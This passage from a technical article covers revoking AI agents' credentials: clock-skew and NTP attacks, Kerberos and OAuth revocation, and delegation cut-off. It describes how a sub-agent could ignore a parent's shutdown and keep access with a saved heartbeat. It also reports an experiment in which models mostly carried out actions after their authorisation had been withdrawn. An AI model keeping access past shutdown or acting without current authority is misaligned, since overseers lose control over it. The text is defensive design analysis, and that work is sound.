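If services accept heartbeats with period numbers ahead of their own clocks, the last heartbeat from a parent agent whose clock is an hour fast keeps working for an hour and 40 seconds after the shutdown. A worse case arises in Deochake's design, where a parent can announce a shutdown by sending a special heartbeat with the largest possible period number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the parent signs this like any other heartbeat, then under the printed algorithm a sub-agent that ignores the announcement can apparently present it as a heartbeat that never expires.

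A service could accept heartbeats dated up to one period ahead, which would let honest sub-agents use services whose clocks were up to ten seconds slow. But neither this limit nor a ban on all future-dated heartbeats would stop a sub-agent from saving the last heartbeat from a parent with a fast clock and using it when its date arrived, much as the thief does in Gong's attack. If the parent's clock was an hour fast, services with the one-period limit would refuse that heartbeat at first and then accept it for about 50 seconds, roughly an hour after the shutdown.

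### Turning back the clock

An attacker who controls a service's source of time can also set its clock back deliberately, so that an expired ticket works again. If a bank ticket expired two hours ago and the bank allows five minutes of clock difference, the attacker has to set the bank's clock back by at least an hour and 55 minutes. The old log of 48 expired bank tickets would then be useful to the attacker.

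Malhotra and colleagues listed how far an attacker had to shift a clock to defeat various systems. Attacks on website certificates required a shift of years, but minutes were enough for Kerberos and for services that check a timestamp on each request. An attacker who could intercept a machine's NTP traffic could shift its clock by hours or even years, partly by exploiting how NTP software behaves at startup.

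In *Time as an Attack Surface*, a paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, Andy Davis recommends that identity systems limit how fast a clock may change and measure durations with a *monotonic clock*, a counter that never runs backwards. If a service's clock can slow down but never go back, an expired ticket stays expired. Gradual slowing can still lengthen the life of later tickets, and it is harder to notice than a backward jump. An attacker could hold a Kerberos service's clock five minutes behind, just within its tolerance, without disrupting honest agents. A five-minute ticket would then work for 15 minutes, because the slow clock and the tolerance would each add five.

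Getting control of a time source may not be hard. Many Linux systems, including small servers that might run an agent's tools, use the *NTP Pool*, a large set of time servers run by volunteers. Beverly and Rye (2026) calculated in *On Borrowed Time* that an attacker could capture most of the pool's traffic in 90% of countries by adding ten or fewer servers. To change clocks as well, the attacker would have to get past the pool's tests, which remove servers that give the wrong time. A malicious server would therefore have to give the correct time to the testers and the wrong time only to its victims.

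*Network Time Security* (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. The client first opens a TLS connection to check the time server's certificate and obtain keys. These keys then protect the time messages, so an attacker on the network cannot forge a reply or replay an old one.

NTS cannot stop an attacker from delaying a message. An NTP client notes the time *T*₁ at which it sends a request and the time *T*₄ at which the reply arrives. The server notes the times *T*₂ and *T*₃ at which it receives the request and answers it. Assuming that both journeys took equally long, the client estimates that the server's clock is ahead of its own by

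½[(*T*₂ − *T*₁) + (*T*₃ − *T*₄)].

If an attacker delays the reply by *D* seconds, *T*₄ grows by *D* and the client sets its clock *D*/2 seconds too slow. To make the clock five minutes slow, the attacker would have to delay the reply by ten minutes. If the client gives up after one second, the attack can shift its clock by half a second at most, which matters little for tickets.

A dishonest or mistaken time server is a bigger problem, because NTS only proves which server sent the time. RDEM Systems' *Must NTS be proven end to end?* (2026) points out that the server got its own time from somewhere, over a link the client knows nothing about. The circular dependence also returns in a milder form, because checking whether a certificate has expired requires knowing the date, which a machine that has just restarted may not know. But the machine's clock only needs to be right to within weeks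 or months for this check, rather than minutes.

*Roughtime*, a newer protocol, is designed for such a machine. The client already holds the public keys of several time servers. It sends a random number to one of them, which returns a signed reply containing that number and the time. The client then derives its next number from that reply and sends it to another server, so the second reply must have come after the first. If the second server nevertheless gives an earlier time, the client has signed proof that one of them was wrong. Roughtime is accurate only to within seconds, but that is enough to check a ten-minute ticket.

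Few time servers offer NTS. Of the seven companies that Huppert and colleagues studied, only Cloudflare and Ubuntu do, and Ubuntu started in October 2025. In *Time servers in Europe* (2026), RDEM Systems, which runs NTS servers itself, found that 217 of 3,162 European time servers (6.9%) offered NTS. It also found ten servers that advertised NTS but did not deliver it.

The NTP Pool cannot simply switch on NTS, because its volunteers would have to share an encryption key, and any of them could use it to impersonate the others. Developers are testing ways around this. According to minutes of a July meeting at the IETF (2026), they had fixed some faults in their test pools and added servers.

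### Designs that need less agreement

A protocol can rely less on clocks instead of making them agree, but this often requires extra messages. Yahalom presented a way to calculate how many messages a protocol needs.

Counters can replace timestamps within a session. Bellovin and Merritt proposed that the two sides agree on a random starting number and add one with each message. The service then has to store only the last number, not a list of recent messages, and can detect a missing message by a gap in the numbers. But a counter doesn't measure elapsed time, so the service still needs a clock to determine when the ticket expires.

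Deochake suggests a version of the heartbeat for machines with unreliable clocks. The parent numbers its heartbeats, and a service accepts one only if its number is one to three higher than the last one it received. Deochake says this limits continued access to 30 seconds if heartbeats arrive in order, but the service must also receive them regularly. If the last number it received was 97 and the parent stopped at 100, it would still accept the remaining three heartbeats a week later. If it has received no heartbeats from a running parent for a minute, it is about six numbers behind and will refuse legitimate sub-agents.

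The protocol that Neuman and Stubblebine published in 1993 keeps the end time but lets the service judge it entirely by its own clock. Security Protocols Open Repository's *Neumann Stubblebine*, an entry in the LSV catalogue, sets out the messages. With the invoice agent and the bank, they would run as follows:

1. The agent sends the bank its name and a random number.
2. The bank sends the issuer a packet containing the agent's name, the agent's number and the time on the bank's own clock, encrypted under the key that the bank shares with the issuer. It adds a random number of its own.
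3. The issuer makes a session key. It sends the agent one copy under the agent's key, and a ticket for the bank that contains another copy and the bank's time. It also passes on the bank's number.
4. The agent sends the bank the ticket, with the bank's number encrypted under the session key.

The bank now reads a time it wrote itself. If its clock is an hour slow, the start and end of the ticket are both an hour out, and the ticket still lasts as long as it should. Only a change in the clock's error during the ticket's life matters. At the drift rate Deochake gives, a ten-minute ticket would be wrong by about 12 milliseconds. An attacker who turned the bank's clock back could still make an expired ticket valid again.

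Until the ticket expires, the agent can reuse it without contacting the issuer. Each reuse takes three messages, in which the agent and the bank challenge each other. *Multiple Authentications With a Nonce-Based Protocol Using Generalized Timestamps* describes a protocol built on the same principle, that whoever creates a timestamp should be the one to check it.

The extra messages create new opportunities for attack. The catalogue lists an attack on the repeated login in which a thief has recorded the ticket but does not know the session key. The thief presents the ticket, and the bank replies with a number for the thief to encrypt. The thief opens a second connection, presents the same ticket, and sends the bank that number as a challenge. The bank encrypts it, and the thief returns the result on the first connection as the answer to the bank's original challenge. The thief still can't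 read or write anything encrypted under the session key, but a bank that relied on the login alone would be deceived. Marking each message with its direction would prevent this.

| Design | What it requires of the clocks | Extra messages | What has to be stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos timestamps | Agreement to within the tolerance | None | Recent authenticators, at the service |
| A challenge at every use | A correct clock at the service, for the end time only | Two per use | Each open challenge, at the service |
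| Davis and colleagues' start-up challenge | A correct clock at the issuer | None at login; two more to set a clock exactly | A clock difference, and the last number used unless numbers are random, at the client |
| Counters | A correct clock at the service, for the end time only | None, if the first number travels with the login | The last number in each session, at both ends |
| Neuman and Stubblebine | A steady clock at the service | One at set-up and two per repeated use, compared with a one-way Kerberos login | Each open challenge, at the service |

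The bank can get most of the benefit of Neuman and Stubblebine's design without the extra messages. Under OAuth it runs its own issuer, so it both sets and checks the end time and can keep the two clocks synchronised. It can allow a few seconds' tolerance on end times, or none, and reserve a wider tolerance for times the agent writes, such as those in DPoP proofs. This stops working when the bank accepts a statement signed by another organisation's issuer, as in identity chaining, because the end time then comes from a clock the bank does not control.

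## Can a ticket be cancelled early, and what keeps running afterwards?

An issuer can cancel a ticket before it expires, but a service keeps accepting the ticket until it receives notice of the cancellation. Cancelling also doesn't stop work the service has already accepted.

Suppose the bookkeeper in the invoice example spots the thief within two minutes, and the bank's issuer cancels the stolen ticket at 09:06. The ticket would have expired at 09:10, so cancelling it shortens the thief's access by four minutes at most. But the thief had already used it at 09:05 to schedule a transfer for noon.

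### What a Kerberos issuer can still refuse

A Kerberos file server checks tickets without contacting the issuer, so the issuer can enforce a cancellation only when someone presents a ticket to it. In the design by Neuman and colleagues, the issuer checks each ticket it receives against a *hot-list* of cancelled tickets, and refuses new tickets and renewals to anyone who presents one on the list. Service tickets that the thief already holds still work until they expire.

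The hot-list can be as simple as a range of authtimes, so one entry covers everything the thief could derive from a login. That entry would also block the tickets of anyone else who logged in during the same few minutes, and they would have to type their passwords again.

An issuer may still honour a stolen ticket in two cases. Neuman and colleagues describe the hot-list check as part of every request to the ticket-granting server, but their account of renewal makes the check optional, so a firm should test whether its own software checks the hot-list at renewal. And if the thief already holds a ticket-granting ticket for another organisation's realm, that organisation's issuer will honour it unless somebody sends that issuer the hot-list.

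An administrator who needs to cancel a ticket quickly could change the file server's long-term key, which would make every outstanding ticket for that server unreadable. This logs everyone out of the server, and it fails if the server keeps the old key for a while to smooth the change.

### Telling the issuer, and asking it

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to cancel a token. The program sends the token to the issuer and identifies itself. The issuer checks that it gave the token to this program and then invalidates it. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens, and recommends but doesn't require the same for access tokens. If the issuer can't cancel access tokens, cancelling the agent's refresh token stops renewals, but the stolen bank ticket still works until 09:10.

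Lodderstedt and colleagues designed this mainly for cleanup, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and say it is not in general a defence against theft. Only the program that received a token can ask for its cancellation, so the bookkeeper has to rely on the agent's software or on any cancel button the bank provides.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader request that would let a company's security software or login provider tell an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. That would stop the theft and the thief's renewals, but also every other agent working for the bookkeeper at that bank. The firm would still need to send separate requests to the mail provider and the accounts company. The February draft was due to lapse on 29 August 2026 unless renewed.

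After the issuer cancels a ticket, the service still has to find out. Some OAuth tokens are *self-contained*, like Kerberos tickets, and a service can check them without contacting the issuer. Others are only reference numbers, which the service must ask the issuer to look up each time. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardises this query, which a service can use for either kind. The service identifies itself and sends the token. The issuer replies whether the token is active and, if it is, can add details such as its end time and what it allows.

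If the bank checks every request with the issuer, it refuses the stolen ticket from 09:06 onwards, apart from any delay between the issuer's own machines. These checks add traffic. If each of the 10,000 agents in the earlier example makes a request every ten seconds, the issuer has to answer 1,000 checks a second, compared with 100 renewals a second for ten-minute tickets that agents replace at half-life. An outage also affects services immediately, because a service that can't get an answer has to refuse everybody or stop checking.

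Richer also tells issuers not to explain why a token is inactive. This keeps information from outsiders, but it means the bank cannot tell a stolen ticket from an expired one, so it doesn't know to check what the ticket's holder did five minutes earlier.

### How long can a service trust an old answer?

Services can reduce the traffic by reusing answers. Richer allows this, but it means a service may act on old information. Suppose the bank keeps each answer for half the ticket's lifetime. If it asks at 09:05 and hears that the ticket is active, it will not ask again until 09:10, when the ticket expires anyway, so the cancellation at 09:06 has no effect.

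The issuer can instead publish a *status list*, a long row of bits in which each bit shows whether one ticket has been cancelled. Each ticket contains its position in the row. A service downloads the whole list and looks up the tickets it receives, so the issuer does not learn which ticket the service is checking. For the 30,000 tickets of the company above, the list takes up less than four kilobytes. The IETF's OAuth working group has designed a format for such lists.

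Let *r* be the time a ticket has left when the issuer cancels it, and *C* the time for which a service keeps its copy of the list. The service will fetch a new copy at some moment between 0 and *C* after the cancellation. If *C* is shorter than *r*, the new copy always arrives before the ticket expires, and the ticket works for *C*/2 longer on average. If *C* is longer than *r*, the new copy arrives in time only with probability *r*/*C*, and the average rises to

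*r* − *r*²/(2*C*).

At 09:06 the bank ticket has four minutes left:

| How long the bank keeps a list | Chance that the new list arrives by 09:10 | Average time the ticket still works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 30 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 100% | 2 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 27% | 3 minutes 28 seconds |
| 1 hour | 7% | 3 minutes 52 seconds |
| 12 hours | 0.6% | Almost 4 minutes |

A service can rely on a list of cancelled tickets only if it replaces the list more often than tickets expire. Any delay before the issuer publishes a new list lets a cancelled ticket keep working for longer. If a cancelled ticket has 20 hours left, even a list replaced hourly cuts that to 30 minutes on average.

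### News instead of questions

The issuer can also notify services when something goes wrong. Microsoft's 24-to-28-hour tokens rely on such notifications, through a system called *continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft has warned that they can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals* specifications, finalized in 2025, define similar messages that companies can send each other, such as a notice that a session has ended. The receiving company decides how to act on a message. This could help with the invoice agent, which has three unrelated issuers, but only if all three services receive the messages and act on them.

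Compare how long a stolen ticket can last under each arrangement, if the thief cannot renew it:

| Arrangement | Longest use after a report | Longest use if nobody reports the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute ticket, no cancellation | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| One-hour ticket, no cancellation | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 28-hour ticket, with Microsoft's signals | 15 minutes | 28 hours |
| Ten-minute ticket, with a question at every request | Until the next request | 10 minutes |

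I would hesitate to give an agent the 28-hour ticket. Signals work well when a company fires an employee, because the company knows it has happened. But the company may not know when a credential has been stolen. The Drift tokens worked for about 12 days before anyone cancelled them.

### Rivest's case against lists

In 1998 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest made the general argument for short lifetimes, writing about the certificates that tie a public key to its owner. At the time, issuers published lists of cancelled certificates at regular intervals. Rivest objected that the party accepting a certificate bears the risk, so that party should decide how recent the evidence must be instead of leaving it to the issuer's publishing schedule. He argued that the holder should supply the evidence, since the holder is the one making a request, and that the simplest proof that a certificate is still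 good is a newly issued one.

He made an exception for stolen keys, for which he proposed separate bureaus that would collect reports and vouch for keys nobody had reported.

Patrick McDaniel and Aviel Rubin replied in 2000 that Rivest's objections depended on assumptions about how people used certificates, and that revocation lists were still the most efficient method in some settings. A list suits a service that checks many certificates because one download covers them all, whereas with reissuing the issuer has to do work for every holder.

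For agents, Rivest's argument seems to me the stronger one, because an agent is online whenever it works and renewing takes a fraction of a second. His point about who sets the limit is also useful to the bank, which can read the time of issue in a ticket and refuse anything more than five minutes old, even if another organisation's issuer made it valid for a day. But his exception applies here, because a thief with the renewal credential can supply recent evidence as easily as the agent can. Somebody then has to report the theft.

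### Work that no longer needs the ticket

All of these methods make a service refuse the next request. Some work makes no further request:

| What survives | Why the end time does not reach it | What would |
|---|---|---|
| An open connection | The service checked the ticket only when the connection opened | Closing the connection when the ticket ends |
| A queued job | The service accepted the job while the ticket was valid | A second check when the job runs |
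| A scheduled trigger | It starts by itself, perhaps every night | A record of which permission it rests on |
| A credential made with the old one | It has its own end time | An issuer that cancels or limits everything derived from the old one |

Kerberos has long had a weakness with connections that stay open after a ticket expires. Neuman and colleagues note that many applications use Kerberos only when a connection starts. If such an application does not also protect the data that follows, nothing guarantees that later messages come from the same party. A thief who connects to the file server at 12:59 may still be reading files at 15:00, even though the ticket expired at 13:00.

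Kerberos handles scheduled jobs better when the job itself holds the ticket, because a postdated ticket has to go back to the issuer for validation before it can be used. That check doesn't help if a thief leaves an order that the service will carry out later without a ticket.

The most dangerous things that can remain after a ticket is cancelled are new credentials created with it. The rule that a sub-agent's ticket must not outlast its parent's covers tickets from the same issuer, but not an account or a permanent key that a thief creates with a stolen administrator ticket. Even a proper cancellation can miss a descendant. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes an agent that is offline when its ancestor loses its authority. One of the offline agent's own descendants may later present a permission saved before that loss, and a service that does not check the whole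 line of descent will accept it.

### The queued message and the reservation

Zhu and Wang ask when an operator can truthfully say that all work that depends on a withdrawn permission has stopped. In their first example, every sign suggests that all the work has stopped, but some of it has not.

Two people, A and B, have each authorised the same remote worker program. Under A's permission, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation at a provider. A then withdraws permission. The agent's controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token, and detects that the agent's process has exited. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase.

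Shutting down the worker would prevent the purchase, but it would also stop B's work, which nobody has cancelled. If the worker keeps running, it may use B's permission to finish A's job.

Zhu and Wang's solution goes roughly as follows:

1. The issuer makes a permanent record that A's permission has ended. They call this the *cut*. From then on, it creates and extends nothing under that permission.
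2. Each service that can carry out an action installs a *fence*. It enters the cut in the same ordered log as its own decisions, and refuses any action under A's permission that comes later in the log.
3. Each service issues a signed receipt for every relevant action it accepted before its fence.
4. For every message that one service sent another under A's permission, somebody must show that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
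5. Work that B's permission fully covers may continue, but only after the system has explicitly moved it to B's permission. If a job needed both people's permission, it stops.

Without step 4, two services could each correctly report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them. Step 2 avoids the clock problems described in the previous section because each service only checks whether a request came before or after its own fence, which doesn't depend on the time anywhere else.

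The operator gets one of three verdicts: the work has stopped, it has not, or nobody can tell. A timeout never counts as proof that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers neither a fence nor a complete account of its pending work, no outside observer can always reach the right verdict. I suspect most services an agent uses today offer neither.

### Which late actions got through

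Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 scripted cases. In the most informative ones, a worker process first confirmed that it had a job scheduled. The controller then intervened and sent a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, and only after that did the worker try to carry out the job. Only the intervention differed:

| Intervention | Runs | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
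| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused both times |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, with a second process that had loaded the old data | 1 | Refused |

A few runs are enough to check fixed rules, as in Kim and Kim's tests. The comparison shows that the fence is what stops a late action. The cut alone prevented new authority, as intended, but the scheduled job already had all the authority it needed.

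The tests are much weaker evidence about real services, because they involved no AI model, network or outside provider, and the "action" was a harmless record in a local file. A separately written program confirmed the outcome of all 17 cases and rejected 44 doctored records, so the records are consistent with the rules. The tests don't show whether a bank or a cloud company could install such a fence at every point where an action becomes final, which is probably the harder problem.

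Zhu and Wang count an action as final once a service has made its last authorisation decision about it. If the bank makes that decision when it accepts a scheduled order, the noon transfer was final at 09:05. The bank would issue a receipt for it, and the operator could get the verdict that all work had stopped even though the money would still leave at noon.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

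*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes deciding whether to allow an action at the moment it takes effect. In its example, an agent prepares a software release, and someone withdraws the only approval while the software stays the same. A service that checks only whether the software has changed still publishes it.

Seventeen security advisories for three agent products describe related failures, all since fixed. In twelve, the agent did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script.

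Santos-Grueiro requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact action, including a live approval whose supporting facts still hold. The same approval must meet both conditions. Suppose the bookkeeper approves an invoice for 240 euros. The supplier then sends a corrected version for 2,400 euros, which the bookkeeper approves but later withdraws approval for. If the bank checks the conditions separately, it finds a live approval for the 240-euro invoice and a withdrawn approval that matches the current invoice. Both checks pass, even though nobody currently approves the 2,400-euro payment.

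Even a capable agent may not notice by itself that its authorisation has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an authorisation changed midway, with the rule stated in the prompt. When a notice arrived in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

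Enforcement at the service worked better. In coding tasks with the first three models, a publishing service that checked only the state of the software let through all twelve releases whose approval was no longer valid, while one that also checked authority let through none. After eleven of twelve refusals without a notice, the agents instead published to a test site, which they had separate permission to use and which their instructions named as the fallback. The authority check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

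Cancelling a ticket early is harder when one organisation holds the approval and another carries out the action, because they cannot check the approval and act on it in a single step. Santos-Grueiro has the approving service issue a reservation, a very narrow ticket that expires soon and can be used only once, for one exact action. If approval is withdrawn after the reservation is issued, the action can presumably still go ahead until the reservation expires, so a small window of exposure remains.

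*AID-Guard* (2026) also checks authority at the point of effect, after checking the request and the permission issued for it. According to Zhu and Wang, it treats a withdrawal as too late to undo the request if the request has already gone to the provider. The system must then find out what the provider did rather than assume that the request was cancelled.

### Removing one delegation and keeping the others

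Cancelling too much is also a failure, because it can stop agents in the middle of a working day. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) works out who should lose authority when someone withdraws one delegation and several agents share a helper.

Suppose the invoice agent and a purchasing agent both delegate to a supplier lookup agent, which uses a register agent to read company registers. If the bookkeeper withdraws the invoice agent's delegation to the lookup agent, the lookup and register agents should both keep working, because the purchasing agent's delegation still stands. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop them both.

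Draw the delegations as arrows leading from the people who granted authority. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents that someone can get to by following arrows in the graph *G*. Removing the arrow *e* should cancel exactly

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, the agents whose every path from a person used *e*. This assumes that one valid delegation is enough. A helper that needs two people's consent requires a different rule.

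Cancellation can also reach too few agents when a delegation chain crosses into another company. If the invoice agent's firm cancels only the agents in its own records, a helper at the other company may keep authority it received only through the withdrawn delegation.

If the bookkeeper withdraws both agents' delegations to the lookup agent at once, the program has to remove both before it works out which agents are still supported. If it checks each withdrawal while the other delegation is still in place, it will find that the lookup agent still has support and will cancel nothing.

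Liu and colleagues replayed 500 LangGraph runs from 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which involved a helper with more than one parent. Their method preserved the shared helper in all 320 cases where cancelling everything below would have stopped it. They chose the workflows, so these figures do not show how often real agents share helpers. Their design does not cover how services are notified of a withdrawal, and a service that has not been notified will apply the rules correctly but to outdated information.

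Short tickets can achieve much the same result more simply. If the lookup agent holds one ticket from each parent, the issuer can stop renewing the one from the invoice agent and keep renewing the one from the purchasing agent. The lookup agent then loses only the invoice agent's authority, within one ticket lifetime. It must still use the right ticket for each job, or it will do the invoice agent's remaining work with the purchasing agent's authority, which is the problem Zhu and Wang raised.

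### The transfer at noon

The bank cancelled the stolen ticket at 09:06, and the transfer scheduled at 09:05 is still waiting. What happens next depends on what the bank checks, and when:

| What the bank checks | What happens at noon |
|---|---|
| The ticket's end time, when the order arrives | The bank pays |
| The ticket's status at the issuer, when the order arrives | The bank pays, because the ticket was still good at 09:05 |
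| The grant, when the money leaves | The bank pays, because the bookkeeper cancelled a ticket and not the grant |
| The ticket's end time, when the money leaves | The bank refuses, along with every honest payment scheduled for later than its ticket's end |
| Whether anyone has reported the ticket behind the order, when the money leaves | The bank refuses |

The bookkeeper could withdraw the whole grant, and a bank that checks grants at noon would then refuse the transfer. But the agent's legitimate payments would stop too.

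For the last row to work, the bank has to store the ticket's identifier with each order and keep a record of a reported ticket for as long as any order made with it is pending. Issuers don't ordinarily keep a record of a cancelled ticket after it expires, because they have little reason to.

It matters even more if the bookkeeper notices the theft only at 09:40, as in the original example. By then the ticket has been useless for half an hour, but the transfer is still more than two hours away. If the agent's software asks the issuer to cancel the ticket, the issuer reports success, because Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same reply for a token that is already invalid as for one that has just been cancelled. The bookkeeper could easily conclude that the danger is over.

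When a ticket is reported stolen, the bank should find every pending order made with it and hold them all until the bookkeeper has reviewed them. The bank cannot tell the thief's orders from the agent's, because both presented the same bearer ticket.
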